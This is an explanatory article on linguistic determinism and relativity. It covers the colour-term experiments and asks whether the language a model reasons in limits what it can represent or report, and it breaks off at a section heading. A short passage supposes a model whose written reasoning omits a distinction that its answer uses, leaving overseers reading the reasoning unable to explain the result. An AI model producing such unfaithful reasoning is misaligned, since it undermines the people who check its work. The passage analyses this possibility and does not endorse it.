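# Linguistic determinism and language models: does the language a model reasons in limit what it can represent or report?

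## What the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis says and how it applies to a language model

The Sapir–Whorf hypothesis is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. It is named after the American linguists Edward Sapir (1884–1939) and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941). The strong form, linguistic determinism, is the claim that a language fixes which thoughts its speakers can have. The weak form, linguistic relativity, is the claim that a language influences how its speakers attend, remember or judge, without limiting which thoughts they can have. Psychologists have tested both forms on people since the 1950s, most often with colours.

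A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Many current models also write out their reasoning in a human language before they answer, so the old question of whether language shapes thought is worth asking about them too. Researchers have begun to ask it, and *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) and *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) all cite Whorf's collected writings.

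Russian has no everyday word for the whole range that English speakers call blue, so a Russian speaker has to choose between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). Suppose someone asks a model, in Russian, whether two paint samples are the same colour, and gives them as the web colour codes #00008B (a deep navy) and #87CEEB (a sky blue). If the model reasons in English and writes that both are shades of blue before answering in Russian, does the English word affect its answer?

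### What Sapir and Whorf wrote

The idea predates both Sapir and Whorf. The survey *Whorfian hypothesis* traces it to a forerunner, the nineteenth-century German philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt, who argued that language constrains a people's view of the world. Sapir took it up almost in passing, in a lecture on what linguistics could offer neighbouring sciences. In *The Status of Linguistics as a Science*, Sapir (1929) wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language. A page later, Sapir made the milder claim that language habits "predispose certain choices of interpretation". Sapir's example was a dozen drawn lines of different shapes, which people see as straight, crooked, curved or zigzag because the words suggest those categories. Sapir did not choose between determinism, suggested by "at the mercy of", and relativity, suggested by "predispose".

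Whorf worked for a fire insurance company, and some of his best-known evidence comes from that job. In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) reported that workers who took great care around full gasoline drums smoked around "empty" ones, although an empty drum holds explosive vapour and is perhaps more dangerous. He blamed the word "empty", which can also mean null or inert, and said the workers acted on that sense. The psychologist Eric Lenneberg later objected that the story shows no causal link between the word and the smoking. It also doesn't compare languages, so it cannot show that speakers of one language think differently from speakers of another.

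Whorf compared English with Hopi, a language of the American Southwest. English speakers count days the way they count men, although ten days are never present at once. Hopi speakers, by Whorf's account, say that someone stayed until the eleventh day rather than for ten days. Whorf concluded that English grammar leads its speakers to picture time as a length divided into units. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later studied Hopi speech and historical documents and found no evidence that the Hopi conceive of time as Whorf had described.

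In *Science and Linguistics*, an article for a technology magazine, Whorf (1940) argued that grammar shapes ideas as well as expressing them, and that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." His general principle is that two people who look at the same evidence will form different accounts of the world unless their linguistic backgrounds are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". If people can calibrate one background against another, their native language does not confine them to one account of the world. Whorf thought the freest observer would be a linguist who knew a great many very different languages.

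### How the remarks became a hypothesis

Neither Sapir nor Whorf stated any of this as a hypothesis. Harry Hoijer, another student of Sapir's, coined the term "Sapir–Whorf hypothesis" at a 1953 conference on Whorf's work. Scholz, Pelletier, Pullum and Nefdt note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* that Hoijer promised to clarify the hypothesis but never stated it.

Two psychologists, Lenneberg and Roger Brown, put the hypothesis into explicit form. They published a study of colour words in 1954, and in 1958 Brown wrote the definitions that Pavlenko (2016), in *Whorf’s Lost Argument*, treats as its final form. Relativity is the claim that where languages differ, thought differs too. Determinism is the further claim that some language pattern is "either necessary or sufficient to produce some thought pattern". For the blues, "necessary" would mean that nobody can have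 the distinction in mind without the two Russian words or a pair like them, and "sufficient" would mean that anyone with the words has it. The names "strong" and "weak" came later. The linguist Julia Penn, who opposed the strong version, helped to popularise them in 1972.

Pavlenko regards the 1950s version as a distortion. Whorf cared much more about grammatical patterns that speakers never notice than about vocabulary, and did not think that language influences colour perception. On this reading, determinism was never Whorf's view. Wolff and Holmes (2010) attribute it to him without hesitation in *Linguistic relativity*, a review of the experiments. Different passages in Whorf's writing support each reading. Brown's wording is more useful here because evidence could show it to be false.

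### What a testable version looks like

Many claims described as linguistic relativity could not turn out to be false. The psychologist Steven Pinker collected five "banal" versions, including the claim that language affects thought because people get much of their knowledge from reading and conversation. Nobody disputes this, and it does not predict any difference between Russian and English. It applies even more strongly to a language model trained only on text, which gets all its information about colour from language. A claim worth testing therefore has to go beyond "language shapes what models think" and specify what difference one language makes compared with another.

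If a language determines thought, as the strong form claims, then some thoughts must be unthinkable for its speakers, not just hard to put into words. That contradicts the philosopher Jerrold Katz's principle of effability, which holds that every language has a sentence for every thought. It also fits poorly with scientific work, much of which involves thinking about things nobody has named yet. English speakers can see that navy is not sky blue, and they can say so with an adjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that if ordinary English did rule out some thought, nobody could state that fact in ordinary English. It might still be true, but stating it would take new terms or roundabout grammar.

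Between the banal and the implausible, the same entry sets out a schema with a linguistic half and a psychological half:

- Feature *F* is obligatory in language *L1* but optional in language *L2*.
- Speaking a language in which *F* is obligatory bears relation *R* to a cognitive effect *C*.

*R* can range from "strictly determines" to "slightly favours", so the schema covers both determinism and relativity. For the two blues, *F* is the choice between *siniy* and *goluboy*, *L1* is Russian and *L2* is English. *C* might be how fast people match colour chips without naming them, which experimenters have measured.

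*F* must be obligatory in *L1* because grammar and vocabulary put no pressure on speakers to mark an optional distinction. English speakers, for example, can say "light blue" or just "blue". If a feature is optional in both languages and the two groups still think differently, the cause could as easily be culture. *C* must be something other than speech. If Russians say *goluboy* more often than English speakers say "light blue", that is a difference in language, which the first half of the schema already covers. One half of a claim can be true and the other false, so a test needs data on both the languages and how their speakers think.

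### Thinking for speaking

The psycholinguist Dan Slobin proposed a more modest effect. When speakers are about to put an experience into words, they pick out the features of it that their language can readily encode. Slobin called this thinking for speaking, "a special form of thought that is mobilized for communication" (quoted in Brown and Levinson 2009, *Language as Mind Tools*). Turkish, unlike English, requires speakers describing a past event to indicate whether they witnessed it or know of it some other way, so they have to attend to that. In Slobin's view, the effect fades as soon as a person stops speaking, writing or translating.

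Eye movements give some support to this. English tends to put the manner of a movement into the main verb ("jog", "roll"), whereas Greek tends to put the path there. Wolff and Holmes describe an experiment in which Anna Papafragou and colleagues tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers as they watched animated movements. When the viewers expected to describe the scene, the Greek speakers were much more likely than the English speakers to look at path over manner. When they only watched, the two groups looked at much the same things until the very end of each clip, when a difference appeared. The experimenters suspected that viewers were silently putting the scene into words to remember it. If so, people can think in words without planning to speak, and the boundary Slobin drew is less clear than it seems.

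Bilinguals offer a clearer test. Many believe they think differently when they change languages, according to *Growth Points in Thinking-for-Speaking*, but that impression can't show how long the effect lasts. A difference that changed with the language a person was preparing to use would favour Slobin, while one that persisted whichever language came next would favour Whorf. In a 2008 study of grammatical gender, Kousta and colleagues found that bilinguals' representations of word meaning varied with the language in use, which favours Slobin. Researchers are still studying whether adults can also relearn the patterns they acquired in early childhood, and Treffers-Daller reviews studies on this question in *Thinking for Speaking and linguistic relativity among bilinguals*.

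Experiments of this sort are hard to control in humans. Pavlenko documents that a second language can alter how people use their first after as little as six months of exposure, even when they began learning it after the age of twelve. Many supposedly monolingual comparison groups are therefore not actually monolingual. The bilingual test is much easier to run on a language model. An experimenter can ask a model the same question twice and change only the language it reasons in, and the second run keeps no trace of the first. With enough money, the experimenter can also train two models from scratch on different languages, whereas researchers cannot randomly assign native languages to children.

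### What happens inside a language model

Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The word "blue" is usually a single token, while *goluboy*, written in Cyrillic, may be two or three. Each entry on the list has its own row of numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the row of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer, before it chooses any word.

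The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds a correction to each hidden state, and the correction depends on the tokens that came earlier as well as on the token itself. In symbols, with $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token number $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for the computation that layer $\ell$ acquired in training,

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

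After some layers, the hidden state of the last token in the Russian question represents more than that token. It can also encode that the text is a question about two colours and that one is much lighter than the other.

Words come back in only at the output step. The model compares its final hidden state $h$ with a row of numbers $w_v$ for each token $v$ on the list, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

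$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}.$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. A chain of thought, the text that a model writes for itself before its answer, is generated in the same way, and each of its tokens becomes part of the input for everything that follows. When the model starts its Russian reply, its input already includes the English sentence about shades of blue.

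That loop matters for the question of limits because the model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only so many steps in sequence. A longer calculation needs more passes, and only the chosen token takes the last layer's result back to the first layer. A choice among 131,072 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. The hidden state's usable content is surely smaller than its storage size, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

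At every layer, the computation for a new token also uses the hidden states that the layer below produced for all earlier tokens, so the written words are not the only link between one step and the next. If the English sentence reduces navy and sky blue to "blue", the hidden states behind that sentence may still preserve the difference. In this case the difference also remains in the text, because the question contains both colour codes.

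### Which language, and what it might limit

The phrase "the language you think in" is reasonably clear for a person, but for a model it can mean the token vocabulary, the language it reasons in, or the mix of languages in its training text. A claim that is true of one of these may well be false of another.

The token vocabulary is the most literal candidate and probably the weakest. A model uses one list of tokens for all its languages, and modern lists generally include tokens small enough to spell any word. A model with no single token for *goluboy* can therefore usually still produce the word, unlike a speaker who lacks it. The list also has no grammar and doesn't force a choice between dark and light blue, so it has no feature *F* for the schema. At most, a word split into many tokens may be harder for a model to handle than a word with its own token.

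The reasoning language is the human language in which the model writes its chain of thought, which is English in the example of the blues. It can differ from the language of the question, and an instruction can often change it. Its influence would resemble Slobin's thinking for speaking, because a model writing in Russian must specify whether a blue is dark or light, which English doesn't require. If the influence comes from the reasoning language, the same model should tend to call the samples the same colour after reasoning in English and different colours after reasoning in Russian.

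The closest thing a language model has to a native language is its training mix, in which English usually has the largest share. The mix shapes the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, so its effects persist when the model switches to Russian. A model that had seen very little Russian might put the boundary between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) in the wrong place whichever language it reasoned in. But a model trained on dozens of languages is more like Whorf's linguist, who knows many different languages, than like a monolingual English speaker.

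"Limit" needs the same care, because language might restrict what a model can represent, what it can work out, or what it can report.

A model represents the difference if its hidden states for the two samples differ in a way that follows the Russian boundary. The schema's requirement of a non-linguistic effect is hard to apply here. A person can press a button, but everything a text-only language model outputs is in some sense linguistic. The best substitutes are answers that contain no colour word, such as a similarity score from 0 to 10, and measurements of the hidden states.

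Reasoning correctly about a distinction takes more than representing it. Suppose the paint shop delivers *siniy* paints on Mondays and *goluboy* paints on Thursdays, charges extra for Thursday deliveries, and the customer wants the total price for both samples. The model's hidden states might separate the two blues perfectly, but the total could still be wrong if the chain of thought calls both samples "blue" in its second line and every later line relies on that word.

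To report the difference, the model has to put it into words that a reader would understand. This is easy in English for the two blues, since "light blue" will do. It would be much harder for a distinction that no human language marks, if models have any. A model can also fail to report a distinction it uses, even when suitable words exist. It could write "both are blue" in its reasoning but charge the Thursday price for only one sample, and someone checking its work by reading the reasoning would find nothing that explained the bill.

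## Colour words and the case against strong determinism

Colour became the standard test of linguistic determinism for practical reasons. An experimenter can specify a colour by instrument rather than by name, and can show the same painted chip to people on different continents. Languages also vary widely in how many general colour words they have, from two to eleven or twelve. If strong determinism is right, people whose language has two colour words should be unable to distinguish, remember or group colours in ways that people whose language has eleven find easy.

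### Naming and remembering before 1969

In the 1950s many linguists and anthropologists assumed that languages divide the spectrum arbitrarily, and the first experiments seemed to support this. Eric Lenneberg and John Roberts tested speakers of Zuni, a language of New Mexico that has a single term for yellow and orange. Zuni speakers had more trouble than English speakers picking out from memory a yellow or orange they had just seen. Zuni speakers who also knew English fell between the two groups.

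Lenneberg and Roger Brown then studied which property of a word could cause this. Their 1954 study measured codability, or how easily people can name a colour. English speakers named a series of Munsell chips, paint samples from a standard system that specifies colours by hue, lightness and saturation. A chip counted as highly codable if people named it quickly, used a short name and agreed on the name. Other participants looked at some of the chips and then tried to find them in a large array. They recognised the codable ones more often, and the advantage grew when they had to remember more chips or wait longer.

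A natural explanation is that people remembered each colour's name along with its look, and relied on the name as their memory of the look faded. But everyone in the study spoke English, so the result is not direct evidence about differences between languages. It also doesn't establish that being easy to name makes a colour easier to remember, since some colours might be easy both to name and to remember because of how human eyes and brains process them.

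### Berlin and Kay's eleven categories

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay came to doubt that colour vocabularies were arbitrary because ordinary colour words translated so easily between unrelated languages. According to Hardin's *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories* (1998), they noticed this in Tahiti and Mesoamerica. For *Basic Color Terms* (1969), they tested speakers of 20 languages in the San Francisco Bay Area and used written sources for 78 more.

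Berlin and Kay needed a rule for which words to count, since English alone has thousands of colour names. A basic colour term had to be a single word whose meaning speakers could not work out from its parts, which excludes "bluish". Its meaning could not fall under another colour term, which excludes "crimson", a kind of red. It had to apply to things in general, unlike "blonde", and it had to come readily to mind for speakers of the language. In doubtful cases, they were wary of recent loanwords and of words that also name an object, such as "gold".

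Kay and Cook describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. An interviewer first asked the speaker for the basic colour terms with no colours in view. The speaker then looked at 329 Munsell chips. Of these, 320 formed a grid of 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other nine ran from white through grey to black. For each term, the speaker marked all the chips it could name and its best example or examples.

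Speakers were inconsistent about where a category ended, even within one language, but their best examples fell in the same narrow regions of the grid whichever language they spoke. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic colour terms from eleven universal categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. The categories are white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. The table compares that order with the number of ways to choose the same number of terms freely from the eleven.

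| Basic terms in the language | What the order requires | Possible sets of that size | Sets the order permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | black and white | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | add red | 165 | 1 |
| 4 | add green or yellow | 330 | 2 |
| 5 | have both green and yellow | 462 | 1 |
| 6 | add blue | 462 | 1 |
| 7 | add brown | 330 | 1 |
| 8 to 11 | add any of purple, pink, orange, grey | 232 | 15 |

Eleven terms can be combined into $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ vocabularies, counting the twelve that have one term or none. The order permits 22 of these, about 1 per cent, and Berlin and Kay fitted their languages into those 22. This comparison makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because the 2,048 include vocabularies nobody would expect, such as one with only pink and purple. The order also constrains very little in the last row. But the middle rows are hard to explain if languages divide colours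 arbitrarily, since the order permits only one of the 462 possible six-term vocabularies.

Languages with few colour terms matter most here. Indiana University's summary of the 1969 data, *Berlin and Kay (1969) on color term universals*, lists two terms for the Dani of New Guinea, three for the Tiv of Nigeria and four for the Hanunóo of the Philippines. At the high end, it lists twelve for Russian, with a question mark. Berlin and Kay recognised that *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) might both be basic terms.

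They later changed their account of what the early terms mean. In the revised version, one word in a two-term language covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. These words are broader than English "white" and "black", so they don't leave the other colours unnamed. Speakers add terms by splitting these broad categories, which can happen along several routes. Kay and Cook regard the main outlines of the original sequence as intact.

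The philosopher Hardin once explained the colour categories as "simply the product of a set of filters" early in the visual system, but by 1998 thought the matter less simple. The standard theory of colour vision has six elementary colours (black, white, red, yellow, green and blue), which leaves the other five basic terms unexplained. It also does not explain why many languages have a basic term for orange, which lies between red and yellow, when Berlin and Kay found none with a basic term for chartreuse, which lies between yellow and green.

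### Categories without words

Berlin and Kay studied naming. Testing determinism also takes evidence of what people can do with colours they have no separate words for.

In experiments published in 1972, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider tested whether colour words affect memory among the Dani, whose language has two basic colour terms, one for dark and cool colours and the other for light and warm ones. Heider showed people a chip, took it away, and asked them half a minute later to find it in an array. The Dani made more mistakes than Americans did, but both groups did better with focal colours, the chips that speakers of other languages had picked as the best examples of red, green, blue and so on. The Dani also learned new names for focal colours faster than for others. In a related study, Heider and Olivier found that Dani speakers and Americans confused similar colours in memory,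 although the two groups named colours very differently. Heider's results reversed Brown and Lenneberg's explanation by suggesting that people remember certain colours well because of how they see them, whether or not they have names for them.

Later studies cast doubt on the focal advantage. John Lucy and Richard Shweder argued in 1979 that focal chips were easier to find in Heider's array, and the memory advantage disappeared when they rearranged the chips to remove this bias. Debi Roberson and colleagues later failed to find the advantage among the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea. But the case against determinism does not depend on it. Dani speakers found the right chip more often than chance in an array where many chips shared one name, so they had remembered something about the colour that its name did not specify.

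Hardin reviews evidence from subjects with no colour words. In 1976 Bornstein, Kessen and Weiskopf showed coloured lights to four-month-old infants. Infants lose interest in a light that looks like the one before it, and these infants' attention revived roughly where adults change from one colour name to the next. Tetsuro Matsuzawa trained a chimpanzee, Ai, to press a different key for a good example of each of eleven human colour categories, then tested her on 215 chips. Ai answered consistently for 74 per cent of them and a human student for 79 per cent, and the two drew the borders in nearly the same places. But Matsuzawa chose the training chips from the centres of the human categories, which biases the comparison towards universal categories. Training with a chip from the border between green and blue might have led Ai to a different set. The infants had no such training, so they are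 stronger evidence that some colour grouping comes before language.

### The World Color Survey and its critics

Anthropologists immediately criticized the 1969 sample. Berlin and Kay had tested only 20 languages, sometimes with a single speaker, and all the speakers knew English and were living in California. Their knowledge of English could have led them to choose the same best examples of colours.

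The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response. Linguist-missionaries collected data on 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, working where the languages were spoken. They tested an average of 24 speakers per language and sought monolingual speakers. This time, each speaker named 330 colour chips, shown one at a time in a fixed scrambled order.

Lucy also objected to Berlin and Kay's method. They had compared the languages by eye, so an investigator decided which "colour" each foreign category would count as. Kay and Cook quote Lucy as saying that the approach "sets up a procedure which guarantees both their discovery and their form".

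In 2003 Kay and Terry Regier answered this with a statistical test. They measured how closely the centres of the survey's colour categories clustered across languages. They then rotated each language's whole naming pattern around the circle of hues by a random amount, which kept its number of categories but made any alignment with other languages accidental. They did this 1,000 times, and the real centres clustered more tightly than those in any of the rotated surveys. Speakers' best examples of each category cluster even more tightly, close to those that English speakers choose. A few languages break the pattern, so these are strong tendencies rather than laws.

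The test refutes the charge that the investigators read the universals into the data. It does not answer a deeper objection, shared by Lucy and the anthropologist Barbara Saunders, that researchers who use a chart of painted chips assume the words are about hue. Harold Conklin had found colour words in Hanunóo that also distinguish wet, fresh things from dry ones, a distinction that painted chips could not reveal. Stephen Levinson, using methods much like Berlin and Kay's, found that speakers of Yélî Dnye, on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, had no established name for whole regions of the chart.

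Using the most saturated chips probably helped the universalists' case too. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people in Kazakhstan to name reds, yellows and greens freely in Kazakh, Russian or English. Their answers matched the expected category 74 per cent of the time for highly saturated samples and 25 per cent for dull ones. Colour categories may vary more between languages for dull colours, which make up much of the world, than for the vivid ones on the chart.

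These objections limit the claim that colour words mean the same everywhere, but they give little support to determinism, because a word that combines greenness with freshness doesn't stop its users from noticing that a dry leaf is green. The survey results are also limited because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, universal tendencies in naming do not show that the remaining differences between languages have no effect on how people perceive colours.

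### Where languages put the boundary

Kay himself found such an effect. In 1984 he and Willett Kempton compared English speakers with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for green and blue. Participants saw three colour chips ranging from green to blue and chose the one most different from the other two. When the boundary between "green" and "blue" fell between two of the chips, English speakers almost always exaggerated the difference between them. Tarahumara speakers did not show this bias.

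In a second experiment, Kay and Kempton let English speakers see only two of the three chips at a time. The experimenter pointed out that the middle chip was greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other, so participants had in effect accepted both names for it. Once the name no longer helped them choose, the bias disappeared. The English speakers could therefore judge the colours without using the boundary between green and blue. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their language had fixed how they saw the colours, but it fits well with the idea that they had used words as a tool.

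Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff found a similar pattern in memory among the Berinmo, who have five basic terms. Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue, but has one between *nol* and *wor* that runs through colours English speakers would mostly call green. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes the usual test, in which people see a colour briefly and then choose between it and a different colour. English speakers did better when the pair straddled green and blue than when both colours had the same English name. Berinmo speakers did better only when the pair straddled a boundary in their own language. Roberson's group later tested the Himba of northern Namibia, whose five terms are broadly like those of Berinmo. According to *Language and Color Perception*, they concluded that even these two similar vocabularies went with different perceptual organisation.

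Korean has colour boundaries within the range of English "green", and Roberson and colleagues found an advantage at such a boundary among Korean speakers only. But Korean and English speakers had the same discrimination thresholds (the smallest difference between two colours that a person can detect). The difference in language affected only how people handled colours that both groups could already distinguish.

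### The Russian blues

Steven Pinker argued that experiments of this kind do not show that language alters perception itself. People asked which of three similar colour chips is the odd one out, without being told what counts as different, may well decide to go by the names. They can also use a name as a backup when they have to remember a chip.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a task to exclude both strategies. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. The task had an objectively correct answer, and all three squares stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember any colours. The colours came from a series of 20 blues running from *goluboy* to *siniy*. The wrong square was two steps away from the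 right one on the harder trials and four steps away on the easier trials.

The experimenters recruited 26 Russian and 24 English speakers around Boston and kept 21 of each for the analysis. Each person did one block of trials with no other task, one while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and one while remembering a pattern of shaded squares. Rehearsing the number occupies the verbal system, while remembering the pattern is about as demanding but not verbal. The table gives average response times in milliseconds on the harder trials. "Across" means the two colours lay on different sides of that person's own boundary between light and dark blue, or one was the boundary colour.

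| Second task | Russian, across | Russian, within | English, across | English, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling two blues apart when the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary between their words for light and dark blue than when they fell on the same side. They kept most of this advantage while remembering a pattern but lost it while rehearsing digits. English speakers had no reliable advantage in any of these conditions, and Russian speakers had none on the easier trials.

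These results count against strong determinism as clearly as they support influence. At the end of the session, the English speakers sorted the same blues into light and dark, and their average boundary was almost exactly where the Russian speakers put theirs. They clearly had the distinction, even though English doesn't require separate words for it. Winawer and colleagues write that the difference is that Russian speakers "cannot avoid distinguishing" light and dark blues. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed the visual system, repeating a number should not have removed the effect, as it did. The effect seems to come from words that are active at the moment of the decision. It also goes beyond Dan Slobin's "thinking for speaking", since nobody in the main task was preparing to describe anything, and all the instructions were in English.

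The speed advantage is now in doubt. Thirteen years later, in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes repeated the matching task in two experiments, with many more trials for each pair of colours. The first compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 controls at the University of Aberdeen. The Russian speakers were about 112 milliseconds slower overall, and neither group was reliably faster when the colours crossed the boundary between the two blues. The second tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow and again found no advantage across the boundary.

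Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 result came from dark colours. People take longer to tell two dark blues apart than two light ones when the background is light. The 2007 analysis averaged the within-category pairs from both sides of the boundary together, so slow responses to dark pairs could have raised that average and made responses across the boundary look fast. Russian speakers were also the slower group in that study, and slow responders tend to show larger differences of every kind. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for why rehearsing a number removed the advantage when remembering a pattern did not, since neither task should change how dark the colours are.

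The Aberdeen experiment was also not an exact repeat. The monitor could not show five of the original 20 colours, and the 2007 paper had not specified the background it used. Most of the Russian speakers came from the Baltic states and had grown up with a second language, and several controls were not native speakers of English. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the digit task. They also found no difference in average speed at their comparison boundary, between *goluboy* and green. An advantage appeared there only when they compared the full distributions of response times afterwards. Since the method had trouble detecting the boundary between blue and green, it might also miss a weaker one.

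The experimenters did find a difference in naming. Russian speakers switched from *siniy* to *goluboy* over a narrower range of shades than English speakers did from "dark blue" to "light blue". The two Russian blues are real categories, but the boundary between them moved when the samples included more dark or more light shades, whereas the boundary with green did not move.

Brain recordings and a simulation also suggest that vocabulary may matter before any deliberate decision. Greek, too, has separate words for light and dark blue. Thierry and colleagues recorded brain responses to the two blues and found greater and faster discrimination in Greek speakers than in English speakers, according to the abstract reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a simulation study from January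 2026, offers a possible mechanism. It compares a "Russian" and an "English" version of a network built to resemble parts of the human brain. Internal responses to different blues differed more in the Russian version (11.93 against 7.92 on the study's measure of dissimilarity), while responses to greens were almost identical in both. The simulation shows that learning two words for blue could make a network of this type respond more differently to the two shades, but it is not evidence that this happens in people.

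### Both sides partly right

Kay and Regier reviewed the debate in 2006 and concluded that universal constraints shape colour naming, and that differences in naming between languages cause differences in how people think about or perceive colour. These claims are compatible because the first is about the origin of colour categories and the second is about their effects. Regier and Kay (2009) later remarked that the traditional debate had not anticipated the newer findings that colour naming is close to optimal and that language affects colour perception mainly in the right half of the visual field, which projects to the left side of the brain, where most people process language. Martinovic and colleagues list four studies that could not replicate the second of these findings, one of them by Michael Webster and Kay himself.

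A model of memory explains why effects of colour words come and go. Suppose a person remembers a colour as a value $m$ on some scale, with uncertainty $\sigma_m^2$, and also remembers its name. The named category has its centre at $c$ and a spread of $\sigma_c^2$. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the original colour is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sigma_c^2\, m + \sigma_m^2\, c}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2}.$$

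When the memory is sharp, $\sigma_m^2$ is close to zero and the estimate is $m$, so the name has no effect. As the memory blurs, the estimate moves towards the centre of the category. The estimates for two colours with different names then move towards different centres, which makes the colours easier to tell apart. The perceptual scale can be common to all humans while the categories vary by language. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* applies a model of this type to English and Berinmo. The model predicts larger effects after a delay or with hard comparisons, and smaller ones when people can see the colours clearly and answer fast. The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Determinism would require the name to determine the answer even when the perception is perfectly clear, and no colour experiment has found that.

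### Why colour vocabularies resemble one another

The other newer finding, that colour naming is near-optimal, partly explains Berlin and Kay's order. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) treat a colour vocabulary as a compromise between precision and size. More colour words let a speaker tell a listener more precisely which paint to fetch, but they also give the speaker more to learn.

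The information bottleneck is a general method for finding the best compromises of this sort. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) sets out the colour version. The speaker has a particular colour $U$ in mind, but only as a slightly blurred mental representation $M$, a cloud of probability around the true shade. The speaker then says a word $W$. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

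$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. $I(M;W)$ is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much a word reveals about the speaker's mental representation. Two words that divide all colours sharply into equally common halves have a complexity of one bit, and four words that divide them into equally common quarters have two bits. $I(W;U)$ is accuracy, or how much the word reveals about the colour itself. $\beta$ is the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. A word can't reveal more about the colour than it does about the speaker's representation of it, so if $\beta$ is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything. As $\beta$ rises above 1, the best vocabulary splits that category, and then splits the parts.

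Zaslavsky and colleagues compared real colour vocabularies with the optimal ones and found them nearly as efficient. Changing $\beta$ alone accounts for much of the difference between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) notes that as $\beta$ increases, new categories appear at distinct points, in roughly Berlin and Kay's order. On this account, a language with two colour words and a language with eleven reflect different trade-offs within the same colour space, and neither vocabulary marks the limit of what its speakers can see.

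Human vision enters the calculation through $M$, whose probability distributions lie in CIELAB, a colour space where distances approximate how different two colours look to a person. The same formula applied to an animal with different receptors would give a different set of best vocabularies. Kay and Cook describe a simulation that also links colour vocabularies to human vision. Artificial agents invented colour words by talking to one another. They were given no colour categories, but the human pattern of just noticeable differences between hues was enough for their vocabularies to match the World Color Survey well.

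### Abstract concepts and learners without eyes

The case against determinism in colour therefore relies on perception shaping vocabulary. People share a visual system that makes some groupings of colours more useful than others, and languages develop words for those groupings. A speaker who has no word for the difference between two colours can still see it, because they have the same visual system as everyone else.

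No sense organ responds to debt, irony or a conflict of interest as the eyes respond to colour, and people learn about such things largely through talk. An experimenter can show a Dani speaker a blue chip without naming it, but has no comparable object to show for a conflict of interest. This makes determinism harder both to test and to rule out for abstract concepts. Someone who has never come across the phrase "conflict of interest" might still recognise one, but the colour experiments are not evidence of that.

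Efficient coding seems to extend beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* applies the same communication model to household objects and animals, and reproduces aspects of the order in which languages acquire general animal terms. The pressure to be brief and informative may thus shape vocabulary in every domain. But the model needs a measure of how similar two things are. People can judge the similarity of animals or containers by looking at and handling them, whereas their judgements about abstract concepts may already reflect the language they speak.

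A language model trained only on text cannot see colour. Information about what people see reaches it indirectly, through sighted writers who compare the sea to the sky or list web codes for shades of blue. Researchers have had models name and compare colours to test how much of human colour structure they can recover from such text. If a model groups colours as people do, a visual system cannot be the reason, so the argument that defeated determinism for the Dani does not apply to the model.

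## Four views of language and thought in a model

Researchers have taken four main views of how language and thought relate in a model. On the limit view, the counterpart of linguistic determinism, text limits what a model can think. On the shared-concepts view, a model thinks in concepts common to all its languages and uses words only for input and output. On the influence view, the counterpart of linguistic relativity, the reasoning language shifts a model's conclusions without limiting them. On the beyond-words view, models have concepts for which human languages have no words.

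### The limit view

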